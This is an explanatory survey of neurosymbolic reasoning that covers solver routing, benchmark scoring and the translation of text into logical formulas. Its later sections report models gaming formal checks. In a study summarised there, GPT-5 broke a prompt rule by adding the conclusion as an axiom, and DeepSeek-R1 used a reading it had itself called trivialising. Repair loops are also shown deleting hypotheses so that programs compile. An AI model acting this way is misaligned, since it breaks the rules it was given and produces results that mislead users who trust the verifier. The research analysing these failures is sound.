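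The model must return one word to choose a solver. Under the prompt's rules, it should choose Z3 for arithmetic, ordering, all-different constraints and any "question with multiple choices". It should choose Prover9 for proofs by contradiction, strict entailment and abstract theorems without numbers, and Pyke for simple chains of if-then rules and searches for relationships, such as those in a family tree. In the office problem, the model chose Z3. The doubtful all-different constraint in that log would have supported this choice, so an extraction error can help a router reach the expected solver.

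Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, use two prompts to choose solvers. The first splits the input into separate problems, breaks each into parts such as premises and hypothesis, and classifies it as logic programming, first-order logic, constraint satisfaction or satisfiability. The second uses these types to plan which solvers to run and in what order. Logic programming goes to Pyke, first-order logic to Prover9, constraint satisfaction to MiniZinc and satisfiability to Z3. A language model then writes the formulas, and another model call converts the solver's result into one of the answer options.

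The categories in this design closely follow the test data. For a satisfiability problem, the prompt requires the fields "trial_description" and "sample_description", and the only satisfiability problems in the test are about whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Xu and colleagues also used a fixed template for each dataset when they converted the problems to plain text, so a model could recognize many problems by their format.

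*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes the third router, which runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer. The router sorts questions into arithmetic, algebra, logic and word problems. A small language model handles the word problems, and exact solvers handle the rest. The router consists of finite automata, each of which reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

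Before an automaton reads a question, a program replaces each word with one of 12 classes, such as number, operator or rule keyword, and cuts the result to 15 symbols. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes *command, number, operator, number*. An algorithm called L\* then learns one automaton for each category in these steps:

1. It submits strings of symbols and gets back whether each belongs to the category. Phi-4-mini, a small language model, supplies this answer for real questions, and a feature-based check supplies it for strings that L\* has made up.
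2. It records the answers in a table. If two strings behave alike under every ending tried so far, it treats them as the same state.
3. It builds an automaton from the table and tests it on 40 labelled questions.
4. If the automaton gets one wrong, L\* adds that string and its beginnings to the table and repeats the process.

If several of the finished automata accept a question, a fixed priority order determines which one is used. Routing takes less than 0.05 milliseconds and requires no call to a language model.

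The L\* router assigned all 100 new questions to the expected category. Hand-written rules, a simple feature-based classifier, and a version of L\* that never queried the language model did the same, so the test is too easy to show any advantage from learning the router this way. The category labels also came from each question's source, with logic questions taken from one dataset, word problems from another, and arithmetic and algebra from separate parts of a third.

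Better evidence supports choosing the solver before the small model starts work. Sadhu and colleagues compared their system with an agent in which Phi-4-mini had the same solvers and chose which to call. Their system answered every arithmetic, algebra and logic question correctly, while the agent scored 95%, 76% and 59%. The agent often failed to call the logic engine, and some of its calls to the algebra solver had faulty syntax. The overall scores, 98.3% for their system and 58.7% for the agent, exaggerate the benefit of choosing the solver first, because the system's score also depends on giving the model up to 512 tokens for each word problem. With a limit of 30 tokens, the system scored 78.0%.

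### What SymbolLKG's routing score measures

Fan and colleagues tested their router on 500 problems, 100 from each of five datasets, and reported that it chose the correct solver for 86.0% of them. The next table lists the routing scores beside SymbolLKG's accuracy on the same benchmarks, which was measured in a separate experiment. AR-LSAT is the set of law-school admission puzzles that includes the office problem.

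| Dataset | Solver counted as correct | Routing score (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | Z3 | 100 | 57.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | Z3 | 100 | 90.8 |
| ProofWriter | Prover9 | 92 | 73.6 |
| FOLIO | Prover9 | 85 | 71.4 |
| ProntoQA | Pyke | 53 | 100 |

The routing score does not predict whether the system will answer correctly. The system answers every question correctly on the dataset with the worst routing, and its answers are least accurate on one of the two datasets with perfect routing. Differences in difficulty account for some of this.

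The score is hard to interpret because Fan and colleagues chose one correct solver for each dataset based on what the solvers were designed for, without running all three to see which worked. A router could therefore get a perfect score by recognizing the dataset and picking its assigned solver. Pan and colleagues used this kind of fixed assignment, and SymbolLKG is meant to improve on it.

Surface clues make the datasets easy to recognize. The router prompt sends multiple-choice questions to Z3, and both Z3 datasets contain only such questions. Fan and colleagues say the router sends FOLIO and ProofWriter problems to Prover9 because of the phrase "true, false, or uncertain/unknown". ProntoQA questions use "true or false" instead. A program that searched for these phrases and sent everything else to Z3 could probably beat 86.0% without reading the premises. Rewording the questions but not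 the premises would test how much the router relies on these clues.

Fan and colleagues compare their result with 33.3% for random choice among three solvers. Always naming Z3 would score 40%, as would always naming Prover9, because each is the expected solver for two of the five datasets.

The labels are also open to dispute. Xu and colleagues treat ProofWriter as logic programming and assign it to Pyke. Fan and colleagues' own prompt assigns simple if-then chains to Pyke, and much of ProofWriter fits that description fairly well. Changing the label would change the measured accuracy of solver selection without changing any answer. If Pyke were the correct label for ProofWriter, SymbolLKG's 92 successes there would become errors, and at most the other 8 problems would count as correct. Its total would be at most 100 + 100 + 85 + 8 + 53 = 346 out of 500, or 69.2%. The reverse change would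 reduce GPT-4o's 98.0% in Xu and colleagues' test to about 76% at most.

### Correct routing and wrong answers

Xu and colleagues tested their system on 2,304 problems from ProntoQA, ProofWriter, FOLIO, the seven-object puzzles of LogicalDeduction, and the clinical-trial set. They too assigned one expected solver to each dataset. They tested the three small models in the table again after fine-tuning (further training) on about 5,000 formalizations written by GPT-4o.

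| Language model | Expected solver chosen (%) | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 92.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.3 | 73.4 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7 | 12.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9 | 26.2 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 8.0 | 41.0 |

Qwen-2.5-7B chooses solvers almost as well as GPT-4o, but before fine-tuning it got only about one answer in eight right when using them. It scored zero on ProntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO because it could not write formulas that the solvers would accept. When it reasoned step by step in words, it scored 95.3% on ProntoQA. Fine-tuning raised its score with solvers to 50.1%, still below the 60.8% it reached on the whole set by reasoning in words.

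The solvers helped GPT-4o a great deal. The model alone, answering directly, scored 65.1%. It scored 75.1% when Xu and colleagues added the router's output to the question as a hint. The 2025 preprint reports a gain of 27% over the first score, and the published abstract reports a gain of 17% over the second. The second comparison is fairer because both systems have the routing information.

The baselines for DeepSeek-V3.1 are less informative. The model scored 7.8% on ProntoQA when answering directly, though every question has two options and guessing would give 50%. It was probably failing to return its answers in the required format.

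To measure the value of routing, Xu and colleagues replaced the router with random choice, and GPT-4o's score fell from 92.1% to 29.0%. If random choice picked the expected solver a quarter of the time, those problems would account for about 23 points, and the other solvers would have been right on only about 8% of the problems they received. The solver components seem to work only on the type of problem for which they were written. The random condition also removed the step that breaks each problem into parts, so the two conditions differ in more than routing. Xu and colleagues did not report what happens when one solver handles everything. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, random choice among three solvers scored 70.7%, or about 62% without the apparent guesses.

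#### FOLIO

The solver gave GPT-4o its best score on every dataset except FOLIO. The table shows accuracy with and without the routing hint. In the third row, the model writes formulas and then reasons over them itself.

| GPT-4o on FOLIO (%) | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.7 | 76.0 |
| Reasoning in words | 64.7 | 71.1 |
| Reasoning over formulas | 66.7 | 53.4 |
| Solver | – | 69.1 |

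Without the hint, every method based on the model alone scored below the solver. With it, a direct answer was right on 155 of the 204 problems and the solver on 141. The difference is small and comes from a single run. Xu and colleagues do not explain why knowing the problem type would help so much with a direct answer.

The third row is easier to explain. In the hinted version, GPT-4o received the formulas prepared for the solver instead of writing its own. The solver got 69.1% of the answers right from these formulas, while GPT-4o got only 53.4%. So the solver improved the reasoning from formulas to answer, but translating the text into formulas lost enough information that answering from the original text worked better.

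#### Where the errors arise

Xu and colleagues divided the wrong answers into six types. Four concern the early stages: an unusable decomposition, a wrong problem type, an unusable router output, and a wrong solver. The fifth is formulas that violate the solver's grammar. These errors dominated for the small models and DeepSeek-V3.1, and fine-tuning greatly reduced them in the small models.

All remaining errors count as "semantic errors", which make up most of GPT-4o's errors. They include formulas that run but mean the wrong thing, and correct solver results that the model converted into the wrong answer option. These failures break different conditions of verifiability, but the published totals do not separate them.

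Wrong problem types were common only on the LogicalDeduction puzzles with three objects, and the system did better on those with seven. Xu and colleagues suggest that the shorter texts contain fewer clues that the puzzle is a constraint satisfaction problem. This fits the suspicion that the classifier relies on surface features of the text, since the puzzles have the same logical form at every size.

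Xu and colleagues also joined problems into random groups of three and counted a group as correct only if all three answers were correct. GPT-4o with solvers scored 54.4%, and the best alternative scored 38.2%. GPT-4o with solvers would have scored about 78% if its errors had been independent and as frequent as on single problems. The model answering directly scored 24.5%, much closer to the 28% expected on the same assumptions. Splitting a longer text into problems and routing each one to a solver therefore seems to cause further errors.

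### Whether confusing Pyke with Prover9 is harmless

SymbolLKG sent nearly half of the ProntoQA problems to a solver other than Pyke, usually Prover9. Fan and colleagues call this confusion "largely benign" because both solvers can follow chains of if-then rules.

They are right about ProntoQA. One of its problems asks whether Wren is not metallic. Wren is a tumpus, and a chain of rules leads from tumpus through wumpus, rompus, impus and dumpus to "not metallic". Pyke and Prover9 can both follow this chain, and there is always a proof to find, because the dataset has only true and false answers and its rules include explicit negatives. SymbolLKG's perfect accuracy on ProntoQA is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues even found Prover9 more accurate than Pyke on this dataset, by 98.8% to 93.6%.

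The claim fails in Ben's case from the voting example, where neither solver can derive anything about his vote. If a system uses the open-world convention with Prover9 and the closed-world convention with Pyke, the user sees "unknown" when the router picks Prover9 and "false" when it picks Pyke.

Sadhu and colleagues' logic engine answers "No" whenever it cannot derive a statement, so it would answer "No" if asked whether Ben can vote, even though the text leaves open whether he has paid. It still answered all 25 of their logic questions correctly.

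A system can choose between the open-world and closed-world conventions independently of the solver, because the code around a solver can report a failed proof as either "unknown" or "false". Xu and colleagues ran the open-world version of ProofWriter on Pyke and got 94.7% of the answers right with GPT-4o. Lam and colleagues ran Prover9 on both versions, and with GPT-4o it scored 95.7% on the open-world problems and 98.0% on the closed-world ones. A system could therefore base its choice of convention on evidence about the source. SymbolLKG's router prompt does not mention the convention.

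Other confusions between solvers can also be harmful. FOLIO contains "either ... or" statements, which the standard form of Pyke cannot express, and Lam and colleagues could not run the dataset on Pyke. SymbolLKG's router sent 15 of 100 FOLIO problems to a solver other than Prover9, but Fan and colleagues do not report how many of those went to Pyke or how many were still answered correctly.

### Measuring what a router gains

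Research on algorithm selection has a more useful test. It starts by running every solver on every problem. From these results one can compute two reference scores, which *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026) defines in the usual way. The *single best solver* is the one with the best overall result when it handles every problem. The *virtual best solver*, often called the oracle, is an imaginary router that always picks the solver that does best on the problem at hand. A real router's score is the share of the distance between them that it covers:

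```
share of gap closed = (router − single best) / (oracle − single best)
```

A router scores 0% if it matches the best single solver, 100% if it matches the oracle, and below 0% if it does worse than the best single solver. The measure is undefined when the oracle is no better than the best single solver, because no router could then improve on that solver.

*Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (Szeider, 2026) reports this measure for problems already in a formal language. Its selector converts the problem file to a vector as ordinary text, finds the ten most similar problems in its records and picks the solver that did best on them. The score is the average running time, with each failure counted as ten times the time limit. On one set of logic programs, the single best solver scored 1,015, the selector 570 and the oracle 440. The selector therefore closed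 77% of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle (445 of 575 points).

Szeider's selector closed between 18% and 89% of the gap across 11 sets of problems. A standard selector, trained on expert-designed features, scored −21% and −22% on two of those sets, which means it did worse than using the single best solver for every problem. Checking a selector's choices against a list of expected solvers cannot reveal such a loss.

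#### An invented example

The two measures disagree in this example, which uses invented numbers. The 100 problems come from two datasets, P and Q. The solver labeled correct is Prover9 for P and Z3 for Q.

| Invented numbers | Only Prover9 is right | Only Z3 is right | Both are right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset P (50 problems) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Dataset Q (50 problems) | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

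Prover9 alone gets 10 + 20 + 5 + 20 = 55 problems right, and Z3 alone gets 15 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 75. At least one of them is right on 90 problems, which is the oracle's score, so routing could gain up to 15 problems over Z3 alone.

Router A always follows the labels. It gets 30 problems right in dataset P and 40 in dataset Q, 70 in total. Router B sends every problem to Z3 except the 10 in dataset P that only Prover9 can solve, and gets 85 right.

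| Invented numbers | Agreement with labels | Correct answers | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Z3 | 50% | 75 | 0% |
| Router A | 100% | 70 | −33% |
| Router B | 60% | 85 | 67% |

By agreement with the labels, router A is perfect. In practice, removing it and sending everything to Z3 would give five more correct answers.

In Wang and colleagues' results, a router that sent ProntoQA and ProofWriter to Pyke, as Xu and colleagues' labels require, and LogicalDeduction to Z3 would average 87.5%. Sending the first two datasets to Prover9 instead would raise the average to 94.8%. Xu and colleagues use different prompts and models, so Pyke may be the better choice in their system, but finding out requires running both solvers.

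*Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) allows for ties in the label by scoring a selection as correct if it matches any of the equally best algorithms. Under this rule, a router would not lose credit for sending Ana's question to Prover9 instead of Pyke. The rule would still weight all real mistakes equally and would not compare the router with the best single solver.

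#### What recent studies report

None of the four studies of solver choice from ordinary text reports the share of the gap closed. Fan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Sadhu and colleagues do not publish a score for each single solver on their mixed sets. Wang and colleagues do, but they omit the oracle's score.

Their results still give a lower bound on how much of the gap the router closed. On the mixed set, the best single solver scored 79.7% and the router 96.0%. An oracle could score at most 100%, so the gap between it and the best single solver is at most 20.3 points, and the router closed at least 80% of it. This is good evidence that routing is worthwhile when the problems are as different as rule chains and ordering puzzles. By the same reasoning, the fixed table that matches each dataset to a solver would close at least 75% of the gap on the three full datasets. The extra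 value of choosing a solver for each problem separately remains small or uncertain.

Studies that choose among language models, rather than among solvers, do publish the necessary figures. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models and 21 datasets, and finds that several recent routers do not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model in that benchmark averaged 68.01, the best router 71.94 and the oracle 91.64. The best router therefore closed 3.93 of the 23.63 points between the best single model and the oracle, or about 17%. Another router scored 61.33, which is below the best single model and gives −28% on the same measure. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight gives 73.10, or about 22%, which is more than any of the routers achieved.

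Lee (2026) reports the share directly in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, from a test of 14 language models on 294 questions of seven types in three languages. The oracle beat the best single model on 29 questions, and a fixed table with one model for each type recovered 21 of these, or 72%. Giving each combination of type and language its own model recovered two more, which left six for a router that uses more than type and language. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so the share would probably be lower on new ones. Each type also came from a single source, so recognizing the type is the same as recognizing the dataset, as in SymbolLKG's test.

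Lee also ran the whole experiment twice with identical settings, and 5.37% of the individual results changed between right and wrong. This is a reason for caution about small comparisons such as the one on FOLIO. Lucky answers also raise the oracle's score, because it needs only one correct answer per question. Lee therefore counted a model as right only if it was right in both runs. The much smaller share in *LLMRouterBench* may also partly reflect luck, since with 33 models, at least one is more likely to guess correctly.

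Symbolic solvers can also be right by luck. Suppose three solvers each receive a bad translation of a true-or-false question, and each has an even and independent chance of being right. In seven cases out of eight, at least one will be right, and the oracle will count the question as solvable. Repeating the runs would not remove an error that a language model makes every time. A stricter oracle would count a correct answer only if someone had checked the formulas behind it.

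#### Choosing after an attempt

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routers, which are methods of choosing among language models, and finds that they reach similar accuracy, far below the oracle. It suggests that a router may need evidence from an attempt at the question, because the question alone is not enough to predict which model will fail.

Symbolic solvers produce some of this evidence immediately, since they return an error when they cannot read a formula. In Lam and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o on the simpler datasets, different problems failed to run on each solver, and no problem failed on all three solvers. A system that tried another solver after each failure could therefore have got every problem to run. This would have helped less on FOLIO, where Z3 and Prover9 both failed on about 25% to 30% of the problems.

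*MCP-Solver* (2025), a tool that connects language models to MiniZinc, Z3 and a third solver, raises the possibility of running all of them in parallel. The solvers are usually fast, but the language model has to write a separate formalization for each, which is already the slowest step in SymbolLKG's work on logic problems. Trying a second solver only after an error would require fewer formalizations, but it would not help with formulas that run and give a wrong answer.

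## Translating sentences into formulas, and the errors that survive

Once a system has selected its premises and a solver, a language model writes the program that the solver will run. SymbolLKG's prompt for Z3 divides this program into seven parts: declare a variable for every entity, create the solver, add every fact, add the relationships, encode the question, run the solver and print the answer. Pan and colleagues give the model a description of the solver's grammar and a few solved examples, with each formula next to the sentence it translates. A Z3 program for the voting example could begin like this:

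```
Person  = DeclareSort('Person')
ana, ben, x = Consts('ana ben x', Person)
Member  = Function('Member',  Person, BoolSort())
Paid    = Function('Paid',    Person, BoolSort())
MayVote = Function('MayVote', Person, BoolSort())

s = Solver()
s.add(ForAll([x], Implies(And(Member(x), Paid(x)), MayVote(x))))
s.add(Member(ana), Paid(ana), Member(ben))
```

### The repair loop

If the model omits the line that declares Paid, Python stops with the message "name 'Paid' is not defined". A repair loop sends the faulty program and the message back to the model, tries the new version, and repeats until the program runs or the loop reaches its limit on attempts. Pan and colleagues also show the model some common mistakes with their corrections.

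The model can clear this message by adding the missing declaration, or by deleting Paid from the rule and the facts, which turns the rule into "all members may vote". Both programs run, so the loop accepts either one. *Sage* (2026), a system that translates mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, addresses this problem. According to the paper, when a loop reacts only to compiler errors, the model often gets the program working again by deleting hypotheses or making them trivial, which destroys the intended meaning.

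The loop never starts if a program runs on the first attempt, even if its formulas mistranslate the sentences. The table shows what the loop changed for GPT-4 in Logic-LM. The last two columns cover only the programs that ran.

| GPT-4 in Logic-LM (%) | Ran before repair | Ran after repair | Right before repair | Right after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 100 | 100 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 99.0 | 99.0 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
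| LogicalDeduction | 100 | 100 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| FOLIO | 79.9 | 85.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| AR-LSAT | 32.6 | 39.8 | 60.0 | 58.8 |

Every ProntoQA program ran the first time, but about one in six gave the wrong answer, with no error message for the loop to use. Fan and colleagues' suggestion that the loop explains SymbolLKG's perfect score on ProntoQA is therefore doubtful, although their Llama model may make more syntax errors than GPT-4 did.

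The loop did help on the two harder datasets. Judging from the percentages, about 12 more FOLIO programs ran, of which about 9 gave the right answer, and about 17 more AR-LSAT programs ran, again with about 9 right. Pan and colleagues note that accuracy tends to level off in later rounds while the share of programs that run keeps rising. They say this is because the solver's messages help the model write well-formed formulas, which may still misrepresent the problem. Fan and colleagues also concede that misreadings can still reach the solver, though their loop reduces syntax errors.

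Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested three kinds of feedback: a bare notice of an error, a detailed error message, and a message with added warnings about suspicious formulas. On texts with irrelevant sentences added, all three reduced syntax errors, but none consistently raised accuracy. Whenever a translation failed to run, the system guessed "true" or "false" at random, so it already got about half of those cases right. The repaired formulas therefore seem to have given the right answer little more often than random guessing did.

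Newer models still make many errors that a feedback loop can catch. In *SemOPT* (2026), where a language model writes optimization programs, 33% to 47% of the candidate programs triggered an error, depending on the dataset. After feedback, 64% to 82% of those programs ran. SemOPT corrects errors in meaning in a separate step, only for programs that already run.

Translation also remains difficult when the language is varied. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) had five recent models translate whole problems for Prover9. They averaged 97.2% on ProofWriter, whose sentences follow templates, but 77.5% on FOLIO, whose sentences were written by people. Some of the failures on FOLIO were programs that did not run. When the same models answered the FOLIO problems directly, they scored 80.0%.

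### Right for Ana, wrong for Ben

The rule that results from deleting Paid looks like this beside the faithful one:

```
Faithful:    ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Paid(x) → MayVote(x))
Unfaithful:  ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x))
```

Ana is a member, so under the unfaithful rule she may vote. The derivation is valid and the answer is right. The error shows up only when the solver is asked about Ben. He is also a member, so the solver concludes that he may vote, but the right answer is "unknown".

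This happens because the unfaithful rule is stronger than the faithful one. If every member has a vote, then every member who has paid has one too. Everything that follows from the faithful formulas therefore also follows from the unfaithful ones. As long as the formulas stay consistent, an open-world solver keeps every correct "yes" and "no", and makes errors only where the right answer is "unknown". A rule that is too weak acts like a missing premise and can only turn a correct "yes" or "no" into "unknown". ProntoQA has no questions whose answer is "unknown", so it can detect an overly strong rule only if the rule leads to a contradiction.

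Some systems use more than error messages. The loop in *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) also starts when the formulas have no solution, and it shows the model a minimal set of conflicting formulas. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) discards a formalization unless it supports exactly one answer option. The rule "all members may vote" would pass both tests, because it contradicts nothing in the text and gives exactly one answer each for Ana and Ben.

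### Four kinds of error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts unfaithful formalizations into mistranslation, fabrication, omission and contradiction. Its list of mistranslations draws on earlier research, including a study of 604,000 faulty translations by students. The table applies the four categories to the voting example and shows what an open-world solver would return. The correct answers are "yes" for Ana and "unknown" for Ben.

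| Category | Error | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Or" for "and" | ∀x (Member(x) ∨ Paid(x) → MayVote(x)) | yes | yes |
| Mistranslation | Reversed implication | ∀x (MayVote(x) → Member(x) ∧ Paid(x)) | unknown | unknown |
| Mistranslation | "Some" for "all" | ∃x (Member(x) ∧ Paid(x) → MayVote(x)) | unknown | unknown |
| Fabrication | Invented fact | Paid(ben) | yes | yes |
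| Fabrication | Conclusion as axiom | MayVote(ben) | yes | yes |
| Omission | Missing fact | no formula for Paid(ana) | unknown | unknown |
| Omission | Dropped condition | ∀x (Member(x) → MayVote(x)) | yes | yes |
| Contradiction | Conflicting facts | Paid(ben) and ¬Paid(ben) | yes and no | yes and no |

Every row except the last gives the right answer to exactly one of the two questions. In the last row, where ¬ means "not", the two facts contradict each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the solver can prove that Ana may vote and also that she may not. A system that tries to prove "yes" first and stops when it succeeds gives the right answer for Ana.

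Kim and colleagues also list errors of negation, scope, predicate, entity and argument order. Examples are easy to find. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) shows Z3 code that requires a condition on repairs to hold for at least one machine when it should hold for every machine.

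Language models make more errors when a negation contradicts common knowledge. Hoppe and colleagues inserted a "not" into their texts to produce premises such as "men are not mortal". When GPT-4o-mini translated these texts into standard first-order logic, accuracy fell by 20 points, although the formulas ran at least as often as before. Hoppe and colleagues infer that the model mistranslated the negation. Models that reasoned in words also lost about 12 points on average, so the difficulty extends beyond writing formulas.

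### Testing whether models bend the formulas

A mistranslation that blocks a proof is a failure of skill. Kim and colleagues instead studied mistranslations that let a proof succeed when a faithful formalization would not. They call these errors "formalization gaming" and define them by their effect, so the term does not imply that the model intends to cheat.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step logic problems. For each problem, the model wrote the premises as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem in Lean 4, then wrote a proof. Lean uses a small trusted program to check every step of the proof. It accepts the proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms, but it cannot check either against the English text. Each condition was run three times, and the models had up to three attempts to fix compiler errors.

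In one-pass generation, the model writes the axioms, theorem and proof together. There were three conditions:

- *Baseline:* the model decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. Its three worked examples include one with the answer "uncertain".
- *Directed:* the model must prove a specified answer or report failure. Each problem runs once with "true" as the target and once with "false".
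- *Nudged:* the task is the same, but the prompt adds that "a straightforward literal translation" may not be enough, and it contains no example of reporting failure.

A single faithful formalization of consistent premises cannot prove a conclusion both true and false, so finding proofs of both is a warning sign. Kim and colleagues also looked for wrong answers backed by accepted proofs, and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge whether the formulas were faithful.

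#### One-pass generation

Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, but a file that states axioms and proves nothing also compiles, and the worked example for "uncertain" is such a file. In the baseline condition, the models answered 85% to 87% of the FOLIO problems and 70% to 72% of the Multi-LogiEval problems correctly. When they answered "true" or "false", they were right 94% to 98% of the time. When told to prove the wrong answer, they usually reported failure. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming.

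The judge classified 95 of 124 wrong answers from the three conditions (77%) as resting on faithful formalizations. If the formulas are faithful and the proof is valid, the conclusion follows from the text, so the answer should be right. There must be a fault elsewhere, such as in the text, the benchmark's label, the match between theorem and answer, or the judge's verdict.

Faulty problems account for some of these cases. Kim and colleagues found dataset errors in eight FOLIO problems. Four share a text stating both that James works in the lab and that he does not. Three share a text about Hannah with a less direct contradiction. It states that she has a student job, that everyone with a student job needs to earn money, and that if she needs to earn money, she does not need to. The eighth has a disputed label. A solver given a faithful translation of contradictory premises can prove any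 conclusion both true and false.

These errors also explain most of the FOLIO problems on which a model succeeded in both directions. There were 7 to 11 such problems, depending on the model and condition, and 0 to 4 remained after Kim and colleagues removed the faulty ones. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) later supplied verified annotations for FOLIO and for MALLS, another collection of sentences with formulas.

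The other 29 wrong answers were based on unfaithful formalizations. Four came from the baseline condition, 8 from the directed condition and 17 from the nudged one. Unfaithful formalizations accounted for 35% of the wrong answers in the nudged condition and 16% in the other two combined. The numbers are small, but the hint seems to have had some of its intended effect. The most common error, with 11 cases, was adding a common-sense fact that the text did not state.

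#### Two-stage generation

In the two-stage design, the model first writes the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In a separate call, it receives this formalization with the original text and must replace the placeholder with a proof. Because the prompt forbids changes to the axioms or the theorem, the model cannot adjust them to suit the proof, which might help keep them faithful to the text.

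GPT-5 broke the rule in 107 of 909 runs by adding axioms while it was writing the proof. After Kim and colleagues removed two cases with dataset errors, the judge classified the remaining 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common-sense fact missing from the text | 17 |
| Invented fact | 13 |
| Axiom that creates a contradiction | 12 |
| Other error | 2 |
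| Faithful addition | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to add axioms as a last resort. It did so on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it added an axiom in only some runs. On those 73, it needed an average of 2.06 attempts in the runs with an added axiom and 1.31 in the others. A program can detect every such addition by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked formulas. Its errors were already in them, so comparing the two stages does not reveal those errors, and the judge could miss them too. In one problem from the one-pass baseline, the conclusion mentions "a design by Max", which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged this reading and concluded "uncertain", but it answered "true". The benchmark's answer was "false", and the judge missed the changed meaning. Kim and colleagues present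 individual cases of this kind but no overall rate, since the judge's counts would leave out the errors it misses.

The two-stage results were worse overall. Accuracy was 59% to 76%, and "true" and "false" answers were right only 70% to 91% of the time. Separating the stages may not be the only cause. The proof prompt requires a valid proof even though some theorems have none, and its only worked example is a successful proof. The model also cannot return to the first stage to correct a bad formula, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage unfaithful additions.

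#### The Olympic medals

One FOLIO problem shows how the two models reacted to the same difficulty. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic Games. The premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, so the proof needs a rule to connect them. Kim and colleagues suggest this one:

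```
heldIn(e, loc) ∧ wonAt(c, loc) → wonAt(c, e)
```

It means that if event e took place in loc, and country c won the most medals in loc, then c won the most medals at e. The text does not state this rule.

GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about Tokyo and the conclusion as a statement about the Games. It could not prove the theorem, so in the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still reported "uncertain" because it had identified the added axiom as illegitimate.

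DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is the same formula as the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but it used the reading anyway. The proof took one step, and DeepSeek-R1 output "true", which matches the benchmark. The proof does not use the location of the last Games, so it would succeed even if the text omitted it.

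A benchmark that compares only answers marks DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong, although GPT-5's original translation was the faithful one. The suggested rule also gives a false result for the 1964 Games, which Tokyo hosted too. It would imply that the United States won the most medals, but the Soviet Union did.

Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand. The judge had missed errors in six cases and flagged some correct formulas in others. Their main findings rest on two models, both since superseded, and on small groups of cases. Some correct answers may also rest on unfaithful formulas that showed none of the study's warning signs. The study is therefore good evidence that these models rarely forced a proof in one pass, but it does not establish how often their formulas were faithful.

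### Sentences that leave assumptions unstated

The medals problem has no proof without an extra premise, and ordinary writing often leaves such premises unstated. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) proposes having a language model supply the missing common-sense clauses to the solver.

Language models can supply missing premises readily, perhaps too readily. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) studies enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise unsaid. The researchers gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, and it wrote one to three steps to connect them. They used the same method to produce "unhelpful" premises that, when added, contradict the claim or leave it open. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), the prompt also tells the model whether the claim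 follows from the premise or contradicts it, and the model writes steps that lead to that result.

Filling in a missing step is reasonable when reconstructing an argument whose author has already reached a conclusion. It is risky when answering questions, because the step that best connects "Ben is a member" to "Ben may vote" is "Ben has paid", which may be false.

Kim and colleagues' taxonomy counts every unstated axiom as a fabrication. "Harry is a person", the premise that LINC lacked, would fall into the same category as "Ben has paid", although their finer classification separates common-sense facts from inventions. Careful readers can disagree about what a text leaves to common sense. The FOLIO problem with the disputed label states that Beijing is in northern China, and the question is whether it is in southern China. The dataset's answer is "uncertain", which Kim and colleagues correct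 to "false". Their correction relies on the premise that no city is in both regions. Unless the text includes that premise, an open-world solver given a literal translation will return "unknown".

### Paraphrases that change the formulas

A model can translate the same sentence differently from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues found that "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about some person in one run and about every person in another. Not every difference is an error. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) points out that one sentence can have several acceptable formalizations, with different names or structure. For example, the voting rule could also take the logically equivalent form "anyone who may not vote is not a paid-up member".

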